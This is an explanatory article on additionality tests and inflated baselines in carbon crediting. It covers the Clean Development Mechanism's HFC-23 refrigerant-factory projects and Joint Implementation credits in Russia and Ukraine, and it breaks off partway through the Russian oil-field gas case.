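# Additionality tests and inflated baselines in carbon crediting, and what they predict for rules that charge only added AI risk

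## How a carbon credit is measured against a world without the project

A carbon credit, also called an offset, is a certificate for one tonne of carbon dioxide, or its equivalent in another greenhouse gas, that a project claims to have kept out of the atmosphere or removed from it. The seller runs the project, such as a wind farm, a protected forest or a furnace that destroys waste gas, and the buyer counts the tonne against its own emissions. Avoided emissions can't be measured directly, so the number of credits depends on an estimate of what would have happened without the project. Researchers have found many of these estimates far too generous. AI safety rules that count only the risk a developer adds to what would exist anyway depend on the same kind of comparison.

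The first large market for carbon credits grew out of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that capped the emissions of industrialized countries. Its Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) credited projects in developing countries, which had no caps, and its Joint Implementation scheme (JI) credited projects in countries with caps. *Are Carbon Offsets Fixable?* (Romm, Lezak and Alshamsi, 2025) reports that about 5.2 billion credits have been issued so far, of which 2.4 billion came from the CDM, 0.9 billion from JI and 1.9 billion from the four largest private registries. The CDM had 7,830 registered projects, according to the United Nations climate convention's final guidance on the scheme (UNFCCC, 2025), and is now closing. Requests for new credits ended on 30 June 2026, and its registry stops handling transactions at the end of December.

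Some buyers use credits to meet a legal limit. Romm and colleagues give the example of Germany: if it had to cut 100 million tonnes, it could fund a renewable power plant in Cambodia expected to save 10 million and then cut only 90 million at home. Governments still make such purchases. Enerdata's *Norway plans to purchase 8.8 MtCO₂ of emission reductions from Morocco* describes a November 2026 deal under the Paris Agreement, Kyoto's successor. Companies under no legal duty also buy credits, so that they can call a flight, a coffee or the whole firm carbon neutral. These voluntary buyers accounted for 76% of the credits retired (used up, so nobody can resell them) in 2024, according to World Bank figures that S&P Global reported. Buyers meeting legal limits accounted for the other 24%, up from 9% a year earlier.

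### The formula and its unobservable term

Governments set out the CDM's rules in the annex to Decision 17/CP.7, which they adopted on the same day as the general principles for the Kyoto schemes in UNFCCC's *Decision 15/CP.7* (2001). The calculation in the annex is a subtraction:

credits = baseline emissions − project emissions − leakage

The baseline is the emissions that would have occurred without the project. Project emissions are what the project actually emits, which its operator can meter. Leakage is the net change in emissions that the project causes outside its own boundary. If a developer pays one landowner not to sell timber, for example, timber companies may fell someone else's trees. Suppose a forest project has a baseline of 1,000 tonnes a year. If continued logging emits 200 tonnes and logging displaced to the next valley emits 300 tonnes, the project should earn 1,000 −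 200 − 300 = 500 credits.

Leakage is hard to estimate but does occur, while the baseline describes emissions in a world that never existed. CDM developers could set the baseline in one of three ways: the site's actual or historical emissions; the emissions of whatever technology would have been economically attractive, allowing for barriers to investment; or the average emissions of similar recent projects that ranked in the top fifth of their category. The baseline could also rise above current emissions where the host country's circumstances justified it, which was reasonable for a growing economy but left considerable room for overestimates. The rules required conservative assumptions, but the developer drew up the baseline and nobody could check it against the facts. Governments therefore settled for a procedure under which a baseline that followed an approved methodology "shall be deemed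 to reasonably represent" emissions without the project.

### Two ways for a credit to be false

Discussions of offsets often treat two questions as one. The first is whether the owner would have gone ahead with the project without income from credits. If not, the project is additional. The second is how much the site would have emitted without that income.

A wind farm burns no fuel, so its credits depend almost entirely on the baseline. *Do carbon offsets offset carbon?* (Calel, Colmer and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual CDM method, which multiplies the electricity the farm generates by the average emissions per unit of power on the regional grid. A farm that delivers 100,000 megawatt-hours to a grid averaging 0.8 tonnes per megawatt-hour would earn 80,000 credits. The 0.8 figure may be accurate, but if the owner would have built the farm without credits because the power sells well,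 the grid would have burned the same amount of coal either way, and the right number of credits is zero.

A project can also be additional and still earn too many credits because its baseline is too high. For example, a landfill operator might buy equipment to burn off methane only because of the credit income. If the site would have released 60,000 tonnes without the equipment, but the baseline is set at 100,000 and the equipment destroys all the methane, then 40,000 of the 100,000 credits represent no reduction in emissions.

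The Clean Development Mechanism's (CDM) definition of additionality made the confusion easier. A project was additional if it cut emissions below what would have occurred in the absence of the "registered CDM project activity". Every wind farm passes if that means a world without the farm, but only the farms that needed the credits pass if it means a world where the farm could still be built without registration. The Executive Board, which supervised the scheme, adopted the stricter comparison in its *Tool for the demonstration and assessment of additionality* (2012). Developers had to include the same project, carried out without CDM registration, in their list of alternatives. The Board also noted there that an additionality test does not replace the separate step of identifying a baseline.

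Additionality is judged yes or no, and a project that passes receives credits for all of its avoided emissions. Newlin and Moffa (2025), in *Partial Additionality*, object that this applies even to a power plant that draws only a small part of its revenue from credits. They would discount the credits such a plant receives. If a dam earns 95% of its income from electricity and 5% from credits, and that 5% decided whether it was built, then the credits caused the entire reduction and full crediting is correct. But a small share makes it less likely that the credits were decisive, and an outsider can rarely tell whether they were. In 2008 the US Government Accountability Office, which Romm and colleagues quote, concluded that "it is impossible to know with certainty whether any given project is additional".

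### What a false credit does under a cap

Suppose a cap allows a group of factories to emit 1,000 tonnes in total. One factory buys 100 credits and emits 100 tonnes more than its share, so the group emits 1,100. If the project behind the credits avoided 100 tonnes elsewhere, net emissions still equal the cap. If the project avoided only 30, net emissions are 70 tonnes higher than if the factory had bought no credits and stayed within its share.

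If a government instead pays for the same project out of taxes, the factories stay at 1,000 tonnes, the project avoids 30, and total emissions fall by 30. The only harm is that taxpayers have overpaid, perhaps by a lot. Calel and colleagues use this contrast to explain why misplaced offsets do more harm than misplaced subsidies. Both waste money, but each misplaced offset also permits a tonne of real emissions. Even a perfect credit leaves total emissions unchanged, and its benefit is that the cut is made where it is cheaper. A credit that overstates its cut adds emissions, unless another credit understates its cut by enough to make up the difference.

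The voluntary market has no emissions cap for a false credit to loosen, so the harm depends on what the buyer would otherwise have done. An airline that buys a false credit instead of cutting its own emissions leaves total emissions higher than they would have been, while one that would have changed nothing has only wasted its money.

Over-crediting means issuing more credits than the tonnes a project avoided, and under-crediting means issuing fewer. Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016), in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, compare the two for a project whose emissions would have risen each year without credits but whose baseline stays flat. In the early years the baseline is too high, and the project receives credits for tonnes it didn't avoid. Later the baseline is too low, and some of the project's cuts earn no credits. If buyers use every credit, the net effect on emissions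 is the over-credited tonnes minus the under-credited tonnes. For example, if the baseline is 100 tonnes a year, emissions without credits would have been 80 tonnes in one year and 120 in the next, and the project cuts its emissions to zero, it receives 200 credits for 200 avoided tonnes over the two years.

For a scheme to work, its baselines must be right on average among the projects that actually take part, though individual baselines can be wrong.

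### Who joins, and who cheats

Five plants would emit 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120 tonnes a year without any crediting scheme. A regulator who cannot tell them apart gives each a baseline of 100 tonnes, their average.

| Emissions without credits | Credits for doing nothing | Cut needed before the first credit | Credits after a cut of 10 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 0 | 30 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
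| 100 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 110 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 120 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

The two cleanest plants earn 30 credits between them without cutting emissions, while the two dirtiest must cut 10 and 20 tonnes before they earn anything. Suppose each plant could cheaply cut 10 tonnes. The three cleanest join because they profit, and the two dirtiest stay out because the cut would earn them nothing. The scheme issues 60 credits for 30 tonnes of real reductions, even though its baseline was correct on average.

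The scheme issues too many credits because entry is voluntary. If the regulator could compel all five plants to take part, and charge the dirtiest for the 10 tonnes by which it still exceeded its baseline, the scheme would issue a net 50 credits for 50 tonnes of cuts. The CDM's rules made participation voluntary, and the private schemes are voluntary too. Economists call the result adverse selection, in which a scheme attracts the participants for whom its terms are too generous, because they know their own situation better than the regulator does. This can happen without anyone lying. In the example, the plant that would have emitted 80 tonnes anyway reported its emissions truthfully and accepted the terms it was offered.

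Selection matters less when plants can make deeper cuts. If every plant could eliminate its emissions at low cost, all five would join and earn 100 credits each, and the 500 credits would match the 500 tonnes avoided. Selection does the most harm when the cuts are small compared with the error in the baseline, because plants then get more credits from the error than from reducing emissions.

Baseline manipulation, unlike adverse selection, requires somebody to act. If the regulator takes last year's emissions as the baseline, a plant that would have emitted 100 tonnes can run wastefully for a year, emit 120, and then sell 20 credits for returning to normal. Munnings and colleagues treat this as moral hazard, the economist's term for rules that reward the conduct they are supposed to discourage. Unlike adverse selection, manipulation can also raise emissions directly, in the year the plant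 is building up its record, before anyone has sold a credit.

A regulator can respond to either problem by deliberately setting baselines low. In the example, a baseline of 80 eliminates the free credits but also drives out most of the participants. Only the cleanest plant still gains from a 10-tonne cut, so the other four emit 40 tonnes that they could have cut cheaply. Every crediting scheme has to trade off paying for nothing against losing reductions it could have had.

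### The approval chain and the tests

The CDM tried to deal with these problems by inspecting each project, following the steps in UNFCCC's *CDM Project Cycle*. The developer wrote a design document with the case for additionality, the baseline and a monitoring plan. An authority in the host country confirmed that participation was voluntary and that the project contributed to sustainable development. An accredited auditor then published the document, took comments for 30 days and decided whether to validate the project. The Executive Board then registered it, and registration became final after eight weeks unless a government involved in the project or three Board members asked for a review. Once the project was running, the developer monitored its emissions, an auditor verified the reductions, and the Board issued the credits. A challenge to issuance could concern only fraud, malfeasance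 or incompetence by the auditor. MECS, a research programme on clean cooking, estimates that registration took about a year on average and issuance about another year.

The chain looks thorough, and Romm and colleagues rate it as more rigorous than that of any other offset programme of its time. Its weakness was that the developer selected and hired the auditor. The rules forbade conflicts of interest and normally required different firms for validation and verification, but the auditor's client still wanted the credits. Romm and colleagues point out that in the private market, registries also earn fees per credit issued, and many buyers look for the cheapest tonne because every credit carries the same nominal value. None of these parties loses money when a baseline is too high.

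Errors also lasted because, when the Board tightened a methodology, the change did not apply to registered projects until their current crediting period ended. Developers could choose a single period of ten years or a period of seven years that could be renewed twice. The rules were unusually good in that developers could not keep the information behind their additionality claims and baselines confidential, so outsiders could recheck it later.

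Private registries copied much of the pattern. Verra, which runs the largest of them, says its draft additionality tool is based on the CDM's tools for additionality, common practice and investment analysis. Verra's *Clarification to CDM TOOL32 Positive Lists of Technologies* (2025) governs how its projects may use another CDM tool. Verra's competitor Gold Standard has also drawn on that tool and is now revising its methods to fit the Paris Agreement, according to its *CDM TOOL 32*. Private rules are sometimes looser than the CDM's. According to the Offset Guide, a handbook for buyers, voluntary standards do not always require validation, and some combine it with verification.

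Four tests of additionality recur across these schemes:

- The investment test: the project does not pay, or pays less than an alternative, without the income from credits.
- The barrier test: some obstacle other than poor returns, such as a lack of trained staff, blocks the project but leaves at least one alternative open, and crediting helps to overcome it.
- The common practice test: similar projects have not already spread through the country without credits.
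- The positive list: the regulator declares a whole class of technology additional, and individual projects need prove nothing further.

In the CDM's version, a developer could choose either the investment test or the barrier test, then checked the result against common practice. A project that was the first of its kind could skip all three. A project that was the only legal option failed, because the law would have brought it about anyway. UNFCCC's *Positive lists of technologies*, a draft of the tool that the private registries later adopted, for example, counts efficient lighting projects as automatically additional in countries with few or no efficiency regulations for lighting.

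The investment and barrier tests depend on facts that the developer knows best, such as expected costs, the return the company would accept and the obstacles it faces. A regulator can demand documents but cannot see how the developer makes the decision. Positive lists avoid this problem because they depend on what is typical for a technology in a country. But they apply the same rule to different projects, just as the five plants shared a baseline of 100 tonnes, and owners who would have built anyway are the most likely to apply.

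## Refrigerant factories paid to destroy HFC-23 under the Clean Development Mechanism

Nineteen factories that destroyed the waste gas HFC-23 had earned 540 million CDM credits by July 2015, according to Munnings and colleagues. That is more than a fifth of all credits the scheme has issued. The projects were almost certainly additional, because a factory had no reason to pay for destroying the gas unless someone bought the credits. The dispute is about the baselines, because operators controlled how much HFC-23 their factories made and could profit from making more.

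### A waste gas worth more than the product

Chemical companies make HCFC-22, a gas for air conditioners and commercial refrigerators, by reacting chloroform with hydrogen fluoride. Some of the chloroform takes up too much fluorine and becomes HFC-23. The process yields between 1.5 and 4 tonnes of HFC-23 for every 100 tonnes of HCFC-22, a proportion called the waste ratio. Factories in developing countries used to vent the HFC-23 into the air.

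*Implications of the CDM on other Conventions* (Schneider, Graichen and Matz, 2005) describes two ways an operator can reduce the emissions. One is to tune the process so that it makes less HFC-23. DuPont had reached a ratio of 1.37% at one plant and told the CDM's Executive Board that this made economic sense. The other is to burn the gas in a furnace, which destroys nearly all of it, whatever the ratio.

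HFC-23 traps so much heat that the Kyoto rules counted one tonne of it as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so destroying a tonne earned 11,700 credits. *Measuring the Clean Development Mechanism's Performance and Potential* (Wara, 2006) calculates what a factory could earn at a credit price of €9. If HFC-23 waste equals 3% of HCFC-22 output, each tonne of HCFC-22 comes with 30 kilograms of HFC-23. Destroying that waste costs about €90 and earns 351 credits, worth about €3,160. The tonne of HCFC-22 sold for about €1,600, so the credits brought in nearly twice as much as the product.

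At these prices, an operator who ran a cleaner process and halved the ratio to 1.5% would save some raw material but lose about €1,580 in credits on each tonne of HCFC-22.

The result depends on the credit price and on how much of the income the operator keeps. Schneider and his co-authors tried three sets of assumptions, and the credit income covered 11%, 103% and 458% of the cost of making HCFC-22. China, where most of the factories were, took 65% of the credit revenue in tax. At Wara's prices, that would leave the operator about €1,100 per tonne of HCFC-22. This is less than the sale price, but more than the roughly €600 a tonne left after paying for raw materials, an estimate from Carbon Market Watch's *Ethically Bankrupt*, a 2010 analysis by the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency. So even after the tax, a Chinese factory could earn more from destroying HFC-23 than from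 selling HCFC-22.

### Two caps on what a factory could claim

The CDM calculated these credits under a methodology called AM0001, which began as a proposal from the companies behind a project in Ulsan, South Korea. Its first versions allowed waste ratios of up to 4% and set no limit on how much HCFC-22 a factory could count. The Öko-Institut, a German research institute, warned that an early version would probably raise global emissions considerably. The Board rewrote the methodology between August 2004 and February 2005.

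The version that most projects used had two caps, set out in the CDM Executive Board's *Revision to the approved baseline and monitoring methodology AM0001*. The first limited the waste ratio to 3% or the factory's lowest annual ratio in its three most recent years up to 2004, whichever was lower. A factory without adequate records had to use 1.5%. The second limited the HCFC-22 that counted towards credits to the factory's highest annual output in the same period. The annual credits were therefore at most:

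creditable HCFC-22 × creditable waste ratio × 11,700

Suppose a factory made 8,000, 9,000 and 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 in the three years, with HFC-23 ratios of 3.4%, 3.2% and 2.9%. It could claim credits on 2.9% of 10,000 tonnes, or 290 tonnes of HFC-23, which is about 3.4 million credits a year.

The ratio cap was meant to stop operators from running the process badly to have more waste to burn, and the output cap to stop them from making unwanted HCFC-22 just to get the by-product. The Board also excluded factories that had not operated for at least three years by the end of 2004, so that nobody would build one to collect credits.

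Under each cap, factories gained nothing by exceeding a historical level but still lost credits by falling below it. A factory that could have cut its HFC-23 waste rate from its historical 2.9% to 1.5% earned fewer credits if it did so, and one whose customers wanted only 7,000 tonnes of refrigerant still gained by making its historical 10,000.

Companies could also have raised the output cap by producing more in 2004, which still counted towards their baselines even though they had known about HFC-23 crediting since 2003. According to Munnings and colleagues, a later version of Wara's paper found that HCFC-22 output at seven projects grew by 25% a year in 2002–04, against a forecast of 16.5% for developing countries. If manipulation explained the whole gap, it would have raised the projects' baselines by about 15%.

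Munnings and colleagues doubt that it explains that much. They found that nine of the 12 projects they studied reduced their waste ratios between 2003 and 2004, and that HFC-23 emissions from the 12 grew by 5.5% that year, against a forecast of 13.5%. The rules may account for some of the difference. The ratio cap used the lowest of three years, so one wasteful year gained an operator nothing, but one year of high output was enough to raise the output cap. An operator who wanted a larger baseline would therefore have increased production rather than the waste ratio.

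### What operators did when they could not earn credits

The CDM required factories to report their production, so outsiders could check how they behaved once crediting began. The campaign group CDM Watch did this in early 2010. Its *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues*, a formal request to change the rule, drew on 163 monitoring reports from the 19 registered projects, 17 of which had already received credits.

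Before crediting, waste ratios ranged from 1.64% to 5.44% across factories and years. After crediting began, most factories held their ratio at the creditable level or just above it. CDM Watch named 11 that did so and argued that chance could not explain the pattern. One of them, a factory in Changshu, China, had predicted in its project documents that it would destroy much more HFC-23 than it could claim credits for. According to Carbon Market Watch's 2010 analysis, its ratio was then 2.89% or 2.90% from 2007 to 2010, against a creditable ratio of 2.88%.

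That clustering is strong evidence that operators could control the ratio and that credits influenced where they set it, but it doesn't by itself establish what the ratio would have been without credits. Waste above the creditable level earned nothing and used up fluorine, so a factory that had been running at 3.5% had a reason to lower its ratio to its cap, while a cleaner factory had a reason to raise its ratio to the cap.

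Two factories provide better evidence because each used up its yearly HCFC-22 quota early and then ran for a time when it couldn't earn credits. Both had much lower waste ratios in those months. One of them, the Changshu Haike plant in China, averaged 1.1% from December 2008 to April 2009, compared with its creditable ratio of 1.64%. If it would have run at 1.1% all year without the scheme, about a third of its credits were for gas that it made only to destroy.

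The UN's own technical advisers confirmed the figure in the CDM Methodologies Panel's *Note on AM0001*. They noted that waste ratios also depend on how hard a plant is running and on the age of its catalyst. But Changshu Haike's output in those months was in its usual range, so a change in load probably doesn't explain the figure. The evidence is still thin because it comes from two plants and two reporting periods.

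The output figures are also suspicious. The Panel counted 12 factories that stopped production when they reached their HCFC-22 quota, six that exceeded it and two that never reached it. One Chinese factory, Zhonghao Chenguang, made a steady 15 to 20 tonnes a day until it reached its quota. It then cut production, shut down in April 2008 and restarted on 1 May, the first day of its next crediting year.

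The World Bank, which had contracted to buy nearly 130 million credits from two of the projects, defended them by arguing that the factories stopped at their quotas because they were operating close to capacity. That might be true of some, but it doesn't explain why Zhonghao Chenguang restarted on the day it could earn credits again. Munnings and colleagues suggest maintenance or ordinary variation as other possible explanations, and they point to a similar factory with the same crediting year that had no such dips in output.

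In the journal article *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, Schneider (2011) used data from the registered projects and found that factories produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits. He also found that the CDM's rules appeared to be the main influence on how much HCFC-22 they made. He concluded that some of the claimed reductions might not be real.

### Why the total may still have balanced

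Munnings and colleagues accepted that the rules rewarded manipulation and estimated whether the projects received more credits in total than the tonnes of emissions they avoided. They studied 12 projects, 11 in China and one in Mexico, which accounted for about 84% of the HFC-23 emissions that the CDM covered.

They started from each factory's emissions in 2002, before anyone knew about the scheme, and projected them to 2013 under three scenarios. They compared the results with the baselines the CDM had assigned. The figures below are in tonnes of HFC-23, out of the total of about 41,500 for which the scheme issued credits.

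| Emissions without the CDM | Over-credited | Under-credited | Net effect on emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: rise, then fall as factories install furnaces anyway | 11,484 | 3,507 | +7,977 |
| Intermediate: grow 4.6% a year to 2007, then stay flat | 5,926 | 5,941 | −15 |
| High: nearly triple, with no furnaces | 187 | 34,187 | −34,000 |

They consider the intermediate scenario a reasonable guide and conclude that over-crediting and under-crediting probably cancelled out. The baselines never rose after 2004 while the market for HCFC-22 was expanding, so a growing factory would soon have emitted more HFC-23 than it could claim credits for. Some factories also had waste ratios above 3% before the scheme and earned no credits for the excess.

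The conclusion depends heavily on the choice of scenario. The low scenario assumes that factories would have installed furnaces without being paid to, although Munnings and colleagues know of none in a developing country that did. The high scenario applies growth for the whole developing world, including factories not yet built, to existing plants. That leaves the intermediate scenario, which rests on one industry expert's view that an existing plant might increase its emissions by up to 25% over five years.

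A few factories also account for most of the under-credited and over-credited tonnes. One Chinese project accounts for nearly 60% of the under-credited tonnes in the intermediate scenario. Its waste ratio was 5.8% in 2002, the year from which the projection starts, but had fallen to about 4.1% by 2004. If the projection had used the 2004 ratio, most of that project's under-credited tonnes would disappear. Two other factories account for two-thirds of the over-credited tonnes, and one of them is the Changshu plant that ran at a waste ratio of 2.89%.

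The finding can be true even with the evidence of manipulation. Suppose a factory would have emitted 115 tonnes a year, and an honest baseline would have been 90, but the operator raises it to 100. The factory destroys 115 tonnes and receives credit for 100, so it has gained 10 tonnes' worth of credits by manipulation and is still under-credited by 15.

The study's figures allow a rough estimate of how much manipulation reduced the emissions cuts. In the intermediate scenario, Munnings and colleagues found a net cut of 15 tonnes of HFC-23 with the assigned baselines and 5,129 tonnes with baselines that no operator could have influenced. The difference equals about 60 million credits. When they assumed that two factories, including Zhonghao Chenguang, would have closed without the credits, net emissions rose by 2,736 tonnes.

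Munnings and colleagues warn that their result may not apply to other kinds of project. Destroying HFC-23 was so cheap that factories joined even when their baselines were far too low, and their uncredited reductions offset the excess credits issued to other factories. If cutting emissions costs nearly as much as the credits are worth, owners with low baselines stay out, and the excess credits are not offset.

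### The regulators' response

The Methodologies Panel reviewed CDM Watch's request in July 2010 and agreed that AM0001 could overestimate reductions. The Board ordered an investigation, and by late August it was reviewing six requests for a total of more than 9 million credits, which it held in the meantime. It then suspended AM0001 while the Panel rewrote it.

In its first draft, in 2011, the Panel offered the Board a choice of 1% or 1.4% for the maximum waste ratio and proposed replacing the highest historical output with the average. CDM Watch (2011) wanted 0.2%. It argued that even at 1% the credits could be worth more than HCFC-22 cost to make, so companies would still gain by producing more of it than they otherwise would. At €9 a credit, a 1% ratio would bring in about €1,050 per tonne of HCFC-22, and a 0.2% ratio about €210. CDM Watch calculated that at 0.2%, destruction would still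 be profitable for factories that already had furnaces, even if credits fell to $1.

The Board also asked about a more generous option. The CDM Methodologies Panel's *Approaches for AM0001* recommended a ratio of 1%, rising to 1.2% for factories that also destroyed HFC-23 from newer production lines that could not earn credits. A factory making 1,000 tonnes on its eligible lines would gain 23,400 credits from the higher ratio if it destroyed at least two extra tonnes of HFC-23. Because this could tempt a company to qualify by building a new line or running a small one wastefully, the Panel required that an ineligible line already exist and be large enough.

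The Board adopted a revised methodology on 25 November 2011, according to UNFCCC's *CDM EB 65 Press Highlights* (2011). The new ratio of 1% would have cut the credits of the factory in the earlier example from 3.4 million to about 1.2 million a year. But, as usual in the CDM, the change did not affect crediting periods already under way. At the same meeting the Board renewed the Ulsan project, effective January 2010, entitling it to up to 4.3 million credits under the old rule, according to PR Newswire's *Massive Climate Subsidies to Super Greenhouse Gas Industry to Continue*.

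Buyers' governments went further. The European Commission barred companies in the EU's emissions trading system from using HFC-23 credits after April 2013, and New Zealand had imposed a similar ban from December 2012. Munnings and colleagues think such bans are poorly justified if the only reason for them is that the projects cut emissions by far less than they claimed.

In *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, a reply to Schneider, Calel (2011) argued that a lower ratio would not solve the underlying problem. Once a factory is producing HFC-23, the Board can either issue credits or let the gas escape. Because the Board prefers destruction, its threat to refuse credits isn't believable, and developers can produce the gas knowing they will be paid. Calel recommended finding a way for the Board to commit itself in advance, or taking such projects out of the CDM and paying for destruction through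 an international fund.

The Board did keep one restriction, its exclusion of newer factories, but this left those factories without credits to pay for destroying their HFC-23. According to the Panel, production lines that could not earn credits made about 288,000 of the 558,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 produced in developing countries in 2009. At a waste ratio of 3%, they could have released HFC-23 equivalent to about 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

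A fund that paid directly for destroying HFC-23 would have cost far less than the credits. In 2010, Carbon Market Watch valued the 218 million HFC-23 credits issued by then at about €2.6 billion, and estimated that destroying all the HFC-23 from developing countries would cost about €49 million a year.

When credit income dried up, the factories still had their furnaces but did not have to run them. At CDM Watch's estimate of eight US cents per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, the factory in the earlier example would pay about $270,000 a year to keep burning its waste gas and earn nothing from it. Researchers cited by Munnings and colleagues expected operators to let their crediting periods lapse and vent the gas, with potential emissions of about 112 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. These were forecasts, and other funding was appearing. China had approved HFC-23 credits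 for its domestic carbon markets in 2013, and by 2015 it was prepared to subsidize destruction at factories already in the CDM, though not at others.

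## Joint Implementation in Russia and Ukraine

Two Russian chemical sites also earned credits for destroying HFC-23, but under Joint Implementation (JI), whose host countries had emission caps. In theory, those caps prevented non-additional credits from raising total emissions. In *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, a study for the Stockholm Environment Institute, Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015) concluded that about three-quarters of the 872 million JI credits issued by March 2015 probably did not represent additional reductions.

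### Why the host should have been careful

Each country with a Kyoto target received allowances for the tonnes it could emit from 2008 to 2012. To issue a JI credit, the host country had to give up one allowance. Kollmuss and colleagues use the example of a country that has 10,000 allowances and would emit 12,000 tonnes if it did nothing. It approves projects that claim to cut 1,000 tonnes, converts 1,000 allowances into credits for those projects and has 9,000 left.

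If the projects really cut 1,000 tonnes, the country emits 11,000 and must find another 2,000 tonnes of cuts, the same as if it had never hosted them. If the projects would have happened anyway, it still emits 12,000 and must find 3,000. The foreign buyer emits 1,000 tonnes more in both cases, but the host makes up for it, so world emissions don't change. A JI host that approved a bad project therefore had to make extra cuts, while a CDM host had no cap and lost nothing by approving one.

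The protection works only if the host needs its allowances. If the same country would emit only 6,000 tonnes, it could issue 1,000 worthless credits and still have 3,000 allowances to spare. No one would cut emissions to offset the buyer's extra 1,000 tonnes, so world emissions would rise by that amount.

Russia and Ukraine, which issued 90% of all JI credits, had more emission allowances than they needed. Russia's target let it emit as much as it had in 1990, but its emissions were already 39% below that level when it signed the protocol. Yeo (2015), in *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme*, attributes the gap to the collapse of industry after the Soviet Union fell. Kollmuss and colleagues estimate that Russia ended 2012 with 5.7 billion spare allowances and that Ukraine ended it with 2.5 billion, more than half of Ukraine's total allocation.

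Russia and Ukraine had little reason to hold on to their spare allowances, which were hard to sell or to use later. Governments sold only about 450 million of the 13 billion surplus allowances. The EU's emissions trading system, the largest market, accepted JI credits but not allowances, so JI let a government turn an allowance that few people wanted into a credit that European companies could use. Saving allowances for Kyoto's second period, which began in 2013, was of little use, because Russia stayed out of it and new rules made Ukraine's surplus almost unusable unless it adopted a much tighter target.

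### Two tracks

JI had two approval procedures. Under Track 1, the host country wrote its own rules, approved the projects and issued the credits. Under Track 2, a UN committee reviewed projects much as the CDM's Executive Board did. Governments had created Track 2 for countries whose emissions accounts did not meet the standard for Track 1, but most countries met it. Developers preferred Track 1 because it had no UN fees until 2011 and a reputation for being less strict. It produced 97% of all JI credits.

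Track 2 was not especially severe either. The committee reviewed nine of its 52 projects and rejected one.

JI also lacked two of the CDM's safeguards. JI developers did not have to show that they had considered credits when they decided to invest, whereas CDM developers had to notify the UN within six months of that decision. A JI project approved in 2012 could also claim credits for every year back to 2008. Ukraine's written rules did require additionality, but an official at the agency in charge told the researchers that the agency "did not make a big issue of additionality". Secrecy wasn't the problem in Ukraine, which published its project documents more fully than most host countries.

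### How the researchers rated the projects

Kollmuss and colleagues drew a random sample of 60 projects from the 642 in a UN-backed database. They matched the sample to the whole scheme by host region, track and project type, based on each group's expected reductions. Design documents were available for 54 of the 60 projects.

They rated each project on its timing and its evidence. The timing was plausible if the owner sought JI status within three years of starting the project, and questionable if it took three to five years. A longer gap made the additionality claim implausible. They then checked whether the developer had applied an additionality test correctly and backed it with data. If a project was questionable on both counts, they also rated its claim implausible.

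Twelve projects, with 14% of the sample's credits, made plausible claims. Sixteen, with 12% of the credits, made questionable claims, and the other 26, with 73%, made implausible ones.

The investment tests were often weak. Developers in the sample said they needed an average return of 15.8%, compared with 9.3% in the CDM, and a higher required return makes it easier to argue that a project isn't worth investing in without credits. Ten of the 18 projects that disclosed their expected return would have exceeded the CDM average without credits. One Russian project had an expected return of 22.7% without them and passed because its developer required 25%.

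The researchers acknowledge that these ratings are judgements made from documents. The timing rule could also be unfair to owners who had counted on credits but had to wait for a slow government. This objection is serious for Russia, which approved no projects until 2010. It is weaker for Ukraine, where the government issued simple letters of endorsement as early as 2004 and one project went from endorsement to finished credits in less than 40 days.

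Nearly half of all JI projects won approval in 2012, and those projects earned 71% of the credits. By then the credit price had fallen from more than €12 in 2010 to less than €0.20. The paperwork cost about €50,000, so a project needed some 250,000 credits to cover it. Owners who depended on credits to keep equipment running had good reason to give up, but owners whose equipment had been paying for itself since 2008 only had to file the documents. Russia's slow and unpredictable approvals had a similar effect, because the projects best able to wait were those that didn't need the money. The low price and the delays therefore made adverse selection worse.

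About three-quarters of the credits were unlikely to be additional, and about 95% came from countries that could have expected a large surplus of allowances before crediting began. Combining these figures gives an estimate that world emissions were about 600 million tonnes higher than if countries had met their targets at home. The estimate assumes that the surplus allowances would otherwise have gone unused and that projects unlikely to be additional cut nothing extra. It also leaves out excess credits issued to projects that were additional. Davis (2015), in *Joint Implementation has undermined global climate ambition, study finds*, puts the damage to the EU's trading system at about 400 million tonnes, a third of the cuts the system required from 2013 to 2020.

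### Coal heaps, oil fields and nitric acid

The six largest project types earned 84% of the credits, and the researchers assessed each of them separately.

| Project type | Share of credits | Main hosts | Additional? | Over-credited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing fires in coal waste piles | 26% | Ukraine | Not plausible | Very likely |
| Energy efficiency in industry and power | 23% | Ukraine, Russia | Questionable | Not assessed |
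| Using gas otherwise flared at oil fields | 14% | Russia | Not plausible | Likely |
| Gas pipelines and networks | 10% | Ukraine | Not plausible | To some extent |
| Destroying HFC-23 and SF6 | 6% | Russia | Plausible | Very likely |
| Destroying N2O at nitric acid plants | 5% | EU countries | Plausible | Unlikely |

The heaps of waste rock around Ukraine's coal mines contain some coal and can catch fire on their own. Most of the projects dug out the coal and sold it to power stations. Their developers claimed credits by arguing that the coal would otherwise have burned in the heap and that it replaced newly mined coal.

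The developers used surveys to estimate how much of the coal would have burned. The surveys found that 78% of heaps in one region and 83% in another had been on fire at some time. The developers treated these figures as the share of the coal that would burn, and assumed that all of it would burn between 2008 and 2012. The surveys don't justify either assumption, because a heap that had smouldered in one corner decades earlier counted towards the 78%. The claimed quantities of coal were also hard to believe, since the projects together would have produced about 24 million tonnes a year, or 30% of Ukraine's coal output.

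Their additionality claims mostly relied on other projects. A developer could point to a similar project that had already passed if the two differed in size by no more than half. One heap project was expected to save almost 3 million tonnes, but its claim depended, through three intermediate projects, on one expected to save less than 0.5 million. Meanwhile, according to Ukrainian news reports, digging coal out of the heaps had become a profitable business.

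In JI's largest project, the oil company TNK-BP earned more than 77 million credits for using gas that it said it would otherwise have flared at ten Russian oil fields. The company decided to go ahead in 2003, two years before the Kyoto Protocol came into force, and began building in 2004. In 2007 it decided that preparing JI documents for the whole project would cost too much, but it submitted them in 2011, won approval in May 2012 and received its first credits, all backdated, that August.

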